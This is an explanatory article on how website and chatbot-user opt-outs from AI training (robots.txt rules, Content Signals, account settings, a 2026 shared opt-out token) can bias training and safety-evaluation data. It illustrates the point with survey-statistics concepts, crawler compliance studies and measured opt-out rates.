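# Do AI training opt-outs bias the data used for alignment and safety evaluation?

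## What is an AI training opt-out, and which data can it remove?

An AI training opt-out is a signal or setting through which a website owner or chatbot user refuses to have their text used to train AI models. These are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous collections of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, and some comes from users' conversations. Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect. Chatbot users opt out by changing a setting in their account.

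People discuss opt-outs mainly as a matter of copyright and privacy, but opt-outs can also bias the data that remain. A poll gives a wrong answer if the people who decline to respond think differently from those who answer. Statisticians call this error nonresponse bias, and it can also arise in a collection of text from which some writers have withdrawn. It could affect both alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, and safety evaluation, which measures how often a model does something harmful. The size of the effect on either depends first on which data an opt-out can reach.

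### From web page to trained model

When a small local newspaper publishes an article on its website, a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, can find and download it. A model developer may run its own crawler, as OpenAI does with GPTBot, or take the page from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawler, CCBot, builds a public archive of the web. The developer then filters the collected pages, removing menus, advertisements, duplicates and pages of poor quality. When GPTBot appeared in 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company also removes sources with paywalls, sources known to gather personal information, and text that breaks its policies, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches web crawling GPTBot, sparking blocking effort by website owners*. The remaining pages form the training corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal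 numbers, until the model predicts that text well.

The newspaper's refusal can take effect before the download or during the filtering. After training it comes too late for that model, because the article's influence is spread across the parameters. Here is a robots.txt file that the newspaper might publish:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
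Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Each group of lines starts with the name of the crawler it applies to. In the first group, the site's owner uses `Disallow: /` to ask GPTBot to collect nothing, since every path on the site begins with a slash. In the second, the owner asks CCBot to skip any page whose path begins with `/archive/` but leaves the rest of the site open to it. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, and `Allow: /` opens the whole site to them. The `Content-Signal` line above it covers how pages may be used after collection. Search engines may index them, but the owner does not want anyone to train on them.

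*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rules of the robots.txt standard to the files of several hundred company websites. Under those rules, a crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the asterisk group. The newspaper's file has no group for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, so ClaudeBot falls under the asterisk group and may download everything. CCBot may download any article outside the archive, and OpenAI or anyone else can then get the article from Common Crawl. An owner who wants to keep an article out of all training has to know the name of every crawler.

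Sites can make a finer choice by naming specific crawlers, because the large developers now use separate ones for separate purposes. Mehri and colleagues list OpenAI's as GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages that users ask the chatbot to open. Google's equivalent, Google-Extended, is a name in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler downloads the page either way, and the Google-Extended entry controls some of what Google's generative models may do with it.

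Content Signals, the scheme behind the `Content-Signal` line, come from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites. They cover search, use in AI answers, and training. Most crawlers do not yet read them, according to specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt*, so for now the line in the newspaper's file states a preference but removes very little data.

A site's terms of service can also forbid training. Crawlers generally do not interpret legal prose, so this refusal removes a page only if someone at the developer reads the terms and drops the site. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a catalogue from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, lists other devices, including a "noai" tag in a page's code and permissions embedded in image files. Embedded permissions stay with an image when someone copies it, but if another site reposts a newspaper's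 article, that site's robots.txt file governs the copy instead of the newspaper's.

Owners who do not trust crawlers to comply can block them. The site's server, or a network such as Cloudflare's that sits between the site and its visitors, recognises the crawler and returns an error instead of the page. In December 2024 Cloudflare launched Robotcop, a tool that converts the requests in a robots.txt file into firewall rules (PPC Land, *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers*). Blocking can remove more than the owner intended. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, warns that Cloudflare's "Block" setting for AI training also shuts out the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft and Apple, while the "Disallow AI Training" setting does not. She adds that a site's host may block crawlers without the owner's knowledge.

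Before training, a developer can still remove text it has already collected. It can compare its stored pages with the sites' robots.txt files and delete the pages of every site that refuses; the remaining text is a compliant corpus. If a site first refused in 2024 but appears in a crawl from 2019, the developer has to decide whether the later refusal covers the earlier copy, since nothing in robots.txt requires it to delete that copy. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists treating a refusal as a deletion as a common mistake, because text already in training sets stays there.

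### The setting in a chatbot account

Companies that run chatbots store their users' conversations, and many train later models on them unless the user opts out. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University read the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic generally left these chats out of training until the autumn of 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the training setting already switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees. The conversations these two companies may train on therefore include few from business users, even before anyone changes a setting.

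Where users live can have the same effect. Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on data from its consumer products, and The Decoder's *Microsoft will start training AI models with user data* pointed out that the company promised to "always ask first" while planning an opt-out. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* exempted the European Economic Area until further notice, so chats from users there were absent from that training data regardless of what those users would have chosen.

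Turning the setting off does not always remove a conversation. Under Anthropic's September 2025 privacy policy, the company could still use an opted-out user's conversations if its systems flagged them for safety review or if the user reported or rated them. The first exception is important for safety research because, under such a policy, the most alarming conversations stay available whoever wrote them, as long as the company's filters flag them, while opted-out users' everyday conversations are removed.

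### The data at stake

Developers use several kinds of data to make a model safe and to test its safety. Pretraining text makes up most of the training corpus and consists of the web pages and books from which a model first learns language and facts. Fine-tuning data consist of example requests with good answers, and preference data record which of two answers a person liked better. Developers use both to shape the model's behaviour after pretraining. They also train safety classifiers, which are separate models that sort messages into harmful and acceptable, on labelled examples of each. Evaluation prompts are the questions and requests that testers give a finished model. Deployment logs record real conversations between users and a released model.

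| Data | Usual origin | Reach of a website's refusal | Reach of a chatbot user's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web crawls, books, licensed archives | Direct, where the developer honours it | Small; only where the provider adds chats |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Paid writers and raters, other models, users' chats and ratings | Slight, mainly for material from forums | Direct for the share that comes from users |
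| Training data for safety classifiers | Labelled web comments, invented examples, flagged chats | Partial | Partial; flagged chats may be exempt |
| Evaluation prompts | Researchers, paid writers, other models | Almost none | None, unless testers draw on real chats |
| Deployment logs | Users' conversations | None | Direct for training; other uses depend on the provider's policy |

The entries follow from how developers obtain each kind of data. They are not measurements, and developers publish little about their mixture of sources.

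Both kinds of opt-out leave human-written test prompts largely unaffected. To test whether a model will explain how to make a poison, a researcher writes the request herself or pays someone to write a few hundred variants, so no crawler collected the requests and no account setting applies to them. Opt-outs can still affect an evaluation in other ways. Some laboratories build safety tests from the chats of users who allow it, and testers often grade the answers with a second model that was itself trained on web text.

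### Refusal, obedience and absence

If a newspaper disallows GPTBot in its robots.txt file and GPTBot complies, an article may still be in OpenAI's corpus because a news aggregator copied it or Common Crawl holds it. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt an "incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears, and other people quote and repost it. An article can also be absent from the corpus without an opt-out, because it was behind a paywall or no crawler found it. Evidence that a publisher opted out, that a crawler complied, or that an article is absent from a corpus is therefore often poor evidence for the other two.

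Sites that refuse AI crawlers are easy to count because robots.txt files are public, but finding out whether crawlers comply takes an experiment. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes one in which researchers set up their own websites and monitored them for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven of them respected robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers, 20 of which never fetched the file.

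In a larger study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days and tracked 130 crawlers that identified themselves. On one busy site, they tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most, ordinary search crawlers were among the least compliant, and crawlers that collect AI data fell in between. Many AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a compliant crawler's name. The sites all belonged to one institution, so the rates may not apply to a newspaper or a forum. But the drop in compliance under stricter rules is a problem for opt-outs, because a ban on all collection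 is the strictest rule a site owner can write.

Several widely reported failures concern page fetching rather than training. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had refused its crawler. A year later Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reported that the program that opens pages at a ChatGPT user's request was reaching sites that disallow it, and that OpenAI explains in its documentation why robots.txt may not stop the program. Neither case shows that a refused page entered a training corpus.

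ScalePost, which monitors crawlers on more than 50 publishers' properties, recorded about a billion requests from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI crawlers in 30 days. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. This small share is consistent with regular checks of the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages under its rules. The share also amounts to 1.5 million requests for the file, or nearly a thousand a day for each property on average.

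The best-known training crawlers mostly followed robots.txt when researchers observed them, but many lesser-known collectors did not. The absence of data from a training corpus is the hardest of the three facts to establish, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial corpus. Researchers can estimate what full compliance would remove by deleting every refusing site from an open corpus. For most commercial models, that is probably more than refusals have actually removed.

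### The shared token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a single opt-out that would spare owners the list of crawler names. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification. An owner adds an ordinary group to robots.txt but addresses it to a use of the text instead of a crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

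As of early December 2026, no company had announced that it was reading the token. Rijo (2026) summarises the companies' plans in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027. Google intends to do so in early 2027, and the *Changelog* for its crawler documentation contained no firmer commitment as of 24 November. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says it is keeping its existing crawler controls. Anthropic has begun the work but given no date, and Meta has made no commitment. The proposal itself, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards, has not endorsed.

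The token covers less than its name suggests. It takes its definition of training from *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from the IETF's working group on AI preferences. The draft defines training as using a text to change the learned parameters of a generative model. According to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026), this excludes classification, ranking and looking up a page to answer a question. On that reading, a forum that uses the token to refuse training has not refused the use of its posts to train a safety classifier, at least if the classifier only sorts messages. Many classifiers are built from generative models, and it is unclear whether the definition covers training those.

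Google plans to treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended too, unless a site mentions Google-Extended separately (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). That can keep the site out of the web-based answers in Google's Gemini apps, so some owners may decide not to opt out.

Old refusals will not carry over automatically to the new scheme. A rule under the asterisk does not count as a refusal through the token, so a site that turns away every crawler today has expressed no preference about training. Microsoft is also retiring two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that owners have used as AI opt-outs since 2023. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that owners who rely on these tags have until 1 March 2027 to set the new preferences. Only attentive owners will switch, so the set of sites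 whose refusals Microsoft recognises may change in 2027 even if no owner has changed their mind.

According to Abu-Fadel, Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. Even if the newspaper added the token and every participating crawler obeyed it, the companies could still get the article from Common Crawl, because the newspaper's robots.txt file does not block CCBot.

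## When does missing text bias what remains?

Missing text biases what remains when the decision to opt out is related to what the text contains. Losing less than a tenth of a corpus can then distort it badly, whereas a corpus that loses two fifths of its text for unrelated reasons can still represent the original accurately. Survey statisticians have studied this problem, called nonresponse bias, for decades.

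The target population is the full set of units (people, texts or conversations) that a sample should represent. A unit's response propensity is the probability that it remains available. For a web page, this is the probability that nobody withdraws it from training, and for a chatbot user, it is the probability that the training setting stays on.

### Why the text is missing

Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing and analyse what is left. Statisticians now sort missing data into three categories based on his work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, illustrates all three with a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading.

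Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every unit has the same probability of being missing. Van Buuren's example is a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. Opt-outs would be MCAR if a web host tested a new AI-blocking setting on a randomly chosen tenth of its customers' sites. On average, the blocked sites would be no different from the rest. A developer would get less text from that host but would have no reason to expect the loss to bias what remained.

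Data are missing at random (MAR) if the probability of being missing is the same within groups that the analyst can observe, though it may differ between groups. Such data are not missing at random in the everyday sense. Van Buuren's scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but an analyst can correct for this if the surface was recorded. Suppose half of all news sites refuse AI crawlers but only a tenth of hobby blogs do, and that among news sites the refusal is unrelated to what a site publishes. The remaining corpus then contains too little news. A developer who knows which sites are news sites can correct for this by giving the remaining ones more weight, because they resemble the ones that refused.

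Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that they are missing still depends on their unseen content after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. For example, a scale may fail more often under heavy objects, or a chatbot user may turn off the training setting because he has started asking about his drinking. A researcher who receives only the remaining chats will find fewer conversations about drinking than users actually have. Knowing each user's country or subscription will not fix this if users who drink heavily opt out more often in every country and on every plan.

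Whether missing text is MAR or MNAR depends on what the analyst knows. If a patient forum refuses AI training because its members describe their illnesses, its text is MNAR for someone who has only a list of domain names. It may be MAR for someone who also knows which domains are patient forums, provided the forums that stay resemble those that leave. Missing web pages are easier to examine than missing chats, because people can usually still read a page after its owner refuses AI training. An analyst cannot tell from the remaining text alone whether data are MAR or MNAR, because the evidence is in the missing text. Van Buuren suggests collecting more information about why data are missing, or testing how much the results change under different assumptions.

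Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that statisticians have used these terms inconsistently. Rubin's paper does not mention missing completely at random (MCAR), and many later authors cite his definition of missing at random (MAR) while using a stricter one. They also note that the simplest definition, which considers one unit at a time, applies only if the units are independent. Opt-outs are often not independent, because a platform may refuse on behalf of all the thousands of blogs it hosts (delegated consent). Even if the platform decided by tossing a coin, which would make the data MCAR, the blogs removed might share a language and a readership. The corpus would be representative on average over many tosses, but the developer has the result of only one, which could leave that language or readership underrepresented.

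### How large the bias is

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 2 of which concern a rare topic, such as the side effects of an uncommon drug. If 8 documents are removed, including one on the topic, the topic's share falls from 2% to 1 in 92, or 1.09%, a relative loss of 46%. If 40 documents were removed at random instead, the expected share would still be 2%, though a single random removal could take both documents on the topic. In a corpus of millions with the same proportions, random removal would barely change the share.

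Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the general rule, which he derived in earlier work. When some units are missing, the average of a trait among those that remain differs from the population average by approximately

```
bias ≈ covariance(propensity, trait) / mean propensity
```

The covariance measures whether propensity and trait rise and fall together. It is positive if units with more of the trait are more likely to stay, negative if they are more likely to leave, and zero if the two have no linear relationship.

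In the example, the trait is 1 for a document on the topic and 0 for any other, so its average is the topic's share. One of the two documents on the topic stayed, a propensity of 50%, and 91 of the other 98 stayed, a propensity of about 93%. The mean propensity over all 100 documents is 92%. The covariance is the average of propensity times trait (0.01) minus the product of their averages (0.92 × 0.02), or −0.0084. Dividing by the mean propensity, 0.92, gives −0.0091, which is the drop of 0.91 percentage points in the topic's share, from 2% to 1.09%.

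A topic's new share is its old share multiplied by the ratio of its propensity to the mean propensity. Here the ratio is 50 to 92, or 0.54, so the topic keeps 54% of its old share. A topic whose documents leave at the average rate keeps its whole share, however high that rate is.

The overall refusal rate enters the formula only through the denominator, but it does limit how large the bias can be. Bethlehem calculates that a survey with a 60% response rate can be wrong by at most 0.82 standard deviations of the trait. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, the maximum was 8.6 standard deviations. A corpus that keeps 92% of its documents has a much lower maximum than either survey. If half of the 100 documents express some opinion, and all eight removed documents are among them, the opinion's share falls only from 50% to 45.7%. But removing just two documents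 could eliminate the rare topic. A low refusal rate therefore protects common traits much better than the rare ones that safety researchers often study.

Evidence from real surveys fits the formula. Groves and Peytcheva's *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008) compiled 59 studies that estimated nonresponse bias in surveys. It found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias, according to a review by the US National Academies. The review notes that if bias had risen linearly with the nonresponse rate, survey organisations could have reduced it simply by working harder to raise response rates. Nobody has assembled a comparable collection of studies for text, but the mathematics is the same for any average, so the number of websites that block GPTBot is a poor guide to how biased the remaining text is.

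The covariance would be a better guide, but Flygare and Hedlin point out in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* that the nonresponse itself makes it hard to estimate. To calculate it for the rare topic, a researcher has to know how many of the removed documents were on that topic.

### Why a larger corpus does not help

Language models learn from so much text that a few missing websites may seem unimportant. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why size offers less protection than it seems to. He writes the error of a sample average as a product of three factors:

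```
error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ
```

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between the trait and whether a unit is in the data, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. In the second factor, f is the fraction of the population that the data contain. The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the trait, which is larger when units differ more. Meng's formula is exact because it uses whether each unit stayed, rather than the probability of staying used in Bethlehem's formula. It requires no assumption about why units are missing, only accurate values for those that remain.

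In the 100-document example, ρ is about −0.22, the second factor is 0.295 and σ is 0.14. Their product is again −0.0091. The equation doesn't include the absolute number of documents, so the error would be the same if the corpus had 100 million documents, with 2 million on the topic, and 8 million were removed, including 1 million on the topic.

Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For a large corpus it is approximately

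```
effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)
```

With the example's proportions, this comes to about 235. A random sample of 235 documents from the original 100 million would estimate the topic's share about as well as a count of all 92 million that stayed. (For a corpus of 100 documents, the figure is about 70, because a random sample from such a small population quickly covers most of it.) A researcher who counted the 92 million would also be far too confident, a paradox Meng summarizes as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The usual margin of error around the estimate of 1.09% would be about 0.002 percentage points, while the true share is 2%.

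Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps the correlation, ρ, tiny. In a random sample from 100 million documents, ρ is typically around 0.0001, and it shrinks further as the population grows. When owners and users decide for themselves whether their text is included, nothing keeps ρ that small. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice, and Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

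Meng's correlation of −0.005 is enough to distort a poll when very few people respond. If 1% of voters respond and the race is tied, the correlation cannot go beyond about 0.1 in either direction. A correlation of −0.005 then means that the response rate is a tenth of a percentage point lower among Trump's supporters than among other voters. That gap is a tenth of the overall response rate, and it would make Trump's support look like 47.5% when it was really 50%.

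The same correlation would do much less harm to a corpus that keeps 92% of its documents. The rare topic's share would drop only from 2% to about 1.98%, and the effective sample size would be about 460,000. The earlier example produces a large error because it removes half of the topic's documents and almost nothing else. Opt-outs would do comparable damage to a real corpus that keeps most of its text only if they were similarly concentrated.

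Researchers could measure the error in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because there were official counts of first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues did this for three American surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021). The largest, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, or between 14 and 20 points if the official count was off by up to 5%. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses per round was about 4 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's estimate of the vaccination rate in April was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

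Education explains part of the error. Adults without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook sample was nearly 20 points too low. If education had explained all of the error, the data would have been MAR, and adjusting for education would have fixed the estimate. But the Census Bureau did adjust its survey for education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may also have had the wrong political mix, since partisanship is related both to vaccination and to answering surveys. Whatever the trait was, the adjustments did not account for it. A developer who reweights a corpus by language and type of website could also fail to account for the trait that causes the bias.

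Surveys in other countries had similar problems. In India, the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week, but Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, calculated that a typical week's responses were only about as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. A carefully designed telephone survey of about 2,700 people was about as accurate as a random sample of 9. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German surveys, found that 29 missed the true vaccination rate among adults under 60 by more than chance would explain. Of those 29, 24 overestimated the rate. Most of the earliest surveys had underestimated it, so the direction of a bias may change over time.

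### Where a corpus differs from a survey

The word "bias" has no definite meaning for a training corpus until someone specifies what the corpus should represent. The vaccine surveys had a clear target, the adults of a country, but nobody has agreed on a target for training corpora. A developer might want a corpus to match all public text, the questions its users will ask, or the opinions of the world's population. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, lists whom a result should describe among the questions a consulting statistician asks about any analysis.

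One possible target is the corpus that the developer would have had if nobody had opted out. Meng's identity holds for any finite population, so a researcher with both versions of the corpus can calculate exactly how opt-outs changed the average of any trait. That calculation doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Suppose programming makes up 10% of the full corpus but only 5% of what users ask about. If opt-outs remove half the programming pages and nothing else, programming falls to 5.3% of the corpus. This is a large bias relative to the full corpus, but it brings programming close to its share of users' questions.

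This can happen because the web was an incomplete record before anyone opted out. Crawlers sample from a list, called a sampling frame, such as the domains in Common Crawl's records. People who publish nothing online are not on any such list, and statisticians call the resulting bias coverage error. The Facebook survey had both coverage error and nonresponse, because it could invite only active Facebook users and only some of them answered. Opt-outs may add to a corpus's coverage error or offset part of it, and researchers cannot use the formulas to tell which without a target that includes people absent from the web.

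Opt-outs also differ from survey refusals because documents can be copied. When someone declines a survey, nobody else gives her answers, but a newspaper article may remain on an aggregator's site after the newspaper opts out. The nearest parallel in survey research is the open web survey, in which, as Bethlehem notes, people can sometimes answer more than once and people outside the target population can take part. In the 100-document example, suppose the rare-topic document that was withdrawn has a copy on a site that stays. Then 93 distinct documents remain, 2 of them on the rare topic, so the topic's share is 2.15%, slightly more than before anyone refused.

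Bethlehem's formula still works if the unit is the distinct text and the propensity is the probability that at least one copy remains. That probability depends heavily on the number of copies. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of being removed, a text with one copy has a 50% chance of disappearing, while a text with three copies has a 12.5% chance. Popular writing tends to be copied more, so it survives refusals better than obscure writing. Copying reduces the total loss, but it can bias what remains even when owners refuse without regard to what they publish. Robots.txt files alone are not enough to estimate propensities, because they don't show how many copies of a text exist.

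Developers also discard most low-quality text on purpose, which no pollster does with respondents. Meng's framework covers this because he counts the analyst's choices about which data to include as part of the selection. A document reaches the final corpus only if its owner allows it and the developer's filters keep it. An opt-out therefore doesn't change the corpus if the filters would have removed the text anyway, as could happen when a paywalled newspaper blocks OpenAI's GPTBot.

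In other cases, filtering adds to the loss. Suppose the filters keep 70% of all documents but only 40% of those on the rare topic, perhaps because they misclassify medical descriptions as obscene. If refusals and filtering are independent, about 20% of the topic's documents remain after both, compared with about 64% of documents overall, and the topic's share falls from 2% to about 0.6%. The formula still holds after deliberate filtering, but a researcher has to apply it to the final corpus, which developers rarely publish.

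The hardest difference to deal with is that Meng's identity concerns averages, and a language model is not an average. Meng describes extending the identity to other quantities as an open problem. Training does, however, lower the average of a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each document. The identity holds for any number attached to each document, including a particular model's loss. If the documents that this model predicts worst are the most likely to be removed, its average loss will be lower on the remaining text than on the full corpus, and further training will do less to improve it on the kind of text that was removed. The identity cannot give the effect on the finished model, because the model's behaviour depends on the training text in much more complicated ways. An effective sample size of 235 describes how well the corpus measures one topic's share,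 and does not mean that a model learns no more from 92 million documents than it would from 235.

A model may depend on the number of documents on a topic as well as their share of the corpus. In the example, random loss of 40% of the corpus leaves an average of 1.2 documents on the rare topic, while the selective loss of 8% leaves 1. Only the selective loss seriously distorts an estimate of the topic's share, but the two are almost equally bad for a model that needs many examples to learn about a rare drug. The MCAR result, that random loss causes no bias, is therefore less reassuring for model training than for polling.

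Models may be less vulnerable than averages in another respect. A language model learns which words are likely to follow a given context, so it can learn a subject correctly even if that subject is underrepresented in the corpus. A related situation is called covariate shift, in which the inputs in the training data have a different distribution from those the model will meet later, but the relationship between input and output is the same. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, give an example from a Japanese employment agency. About 79% of the people in its data had a university degree, compared with 35% of job changers in the official statistics. A model could still learn from the agency's data how likely a graduate of a certain age is to get a pay rise, as long as such graduates are equally likely to get one outside the agency.

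Suppose a corpus has 200 posts about a drug, half warning against it and half recommending it. If opt-outs remove 100 posts regardless of their opinion, the model trains on fewer posts about the drug, but warnings still make up about half of them. If opt-outs instead remove 60 warnings and only 30 recommendations, warnings make up 40 of the remaining 110 posts, or 36%. The model would then answer a question about the drug from a slanted set of posts, and nothing in the question would reveal the slant.

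Rubin's original result supports the same distinction. It covers likelihood methods, which choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable, including ordinary language model pretraining. An analyst using one can ignore why data are missing if they are missing at random (MAR) and the parameters that govern the missingness are distinct from those of interest. This suggests that opt-outs do little to distort what a model learns about a subject if the context accounts for them, as when whole subjects become rarer, but can distort it if they depend on what people say about the subject. Even in the first case, a model of limited size is likely to learn less about subjects it rarely sees.

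Comparisons can also be more reliable than averages. In the Facebook data, Yang and colleagues found a larger effective sample size for changes in vaccination over time, and for the difference between women and men, than for the overall rate. Subtracting one estimate from another removes their bias if it is the same in both. In the American data, however, Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so the survey exaggerated the increase as well as the level. Similarly, comparing two models on the same skewed set of chats may be fair even if both scores are wrong, but comparing results from different years may not be fair if more users opted out in between.

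The objection about models does not apply to quantities in safety work that are ordinary averages. For example, the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful is an average over conversations. If a company estimates that share from the logs of users who left the training setting on, Bethlehem's formula and Meng's identity apply directly, with all users' conversations as the target population.

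## How common are opt-outs, and who sets them?

Published opt-out rates range from under 1% of websites to over half, mainly because researchers have counted different sites, signals and crawlers. Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training, while most large news publishers block at least one AI crawler. When an ordinary site does opt out, the company that runs its software often set the opt-out, and the site's owner may not know about it.

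### Why the counts disagree

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit of opt-outs by the websites that supply AI training data. They examined 14,000 web domains from the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and tracked each domain's robots.txt file through archived copies from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if it fully blocked at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI developers and web archives. Of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, 26.5% were restricted, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

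Large domains refuse more often, so opt-outs cover a larger share of text than of domains. Longpre and colleagues measured text in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In April 2024, restricted domains held 5% to 7% of the tokens in each corpus, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Of the tokens from the largest domains, 20% to 33% were restricted, up from under 3% a year earlier. Most of the rise came after OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023. By that November, 578,000 websites named GPTBot in their robots.txt files, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025), though that count includes any site that named the crawler to allow it.

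The most detailed count of ordinary websites comes from Lawenda (2026), *Who sets the consent signal?* Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, added more Polish domains from other sources, and visited them all in October. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages, used a Content Signal against training, or published another refusal aimed at AI or text mining.

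Even within one country, the opt-out rate depends heavily on which sites a researcher samples. Sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, the rate was 31.3%, about 45 times the rate for Germany as a whole.

Other samples of popular sites fall between these extremes. Lawenda cites a count by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found in 2025 that 10.6% of the million most popular sites in Chrome's browsing data fully blocked GPTBot. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 popular sites in September 2026. Of these, 12.7% had at least one rule blocking a named AI crawler, and another 27.2% had a blanket ban on crawlers without naming any AI crawler. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, added the two figures to get the "four in 10" in its headline.

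Some of those blanket bans may be older than AI crawlers, so they are little evidence of what the owner thinks of AI, though they still keep the text from crawlers that comply. Lawenda left them out of his main count. Including them would have raised his range only to 1.19–4.03%, so they seem much rarer on ordinary European sites than on the popular ones in Zyte's sample.

The definition of an opt-out matters most for terms of service. Longpre and colleagues looked for terms that restrict crawling or AI use and found them on domains holding 43% of C4's tokens and more than half of those in RefinedWeb and Dolma, with wide margins of error. Lawenda looked only for clauses that refuse text mining or AI training and found them on fewer than 0.1% of sites in every country. Only the earlier study counts a general ban on scraping as a restriction.

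Files designed specifically for AI add few opt-outs to the total so far. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, surveyed about 4 million domains in 2026 and found that robots.txt was still the main way to set permissions for crawlers. Newer files such as ai.txt appeared mostly on technology sites.

News publishers opt out far more often than other sites. At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. It found that 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers, ranging from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the United States. In *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies*, the consultancy FT Strategies reports that 39 of 70 large publishers (56%) fully blocked GPTBot on 14 July 2026. It deliberately included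 publishers involved in public debates about AI licensing, so the figure does not describe the whole industry.

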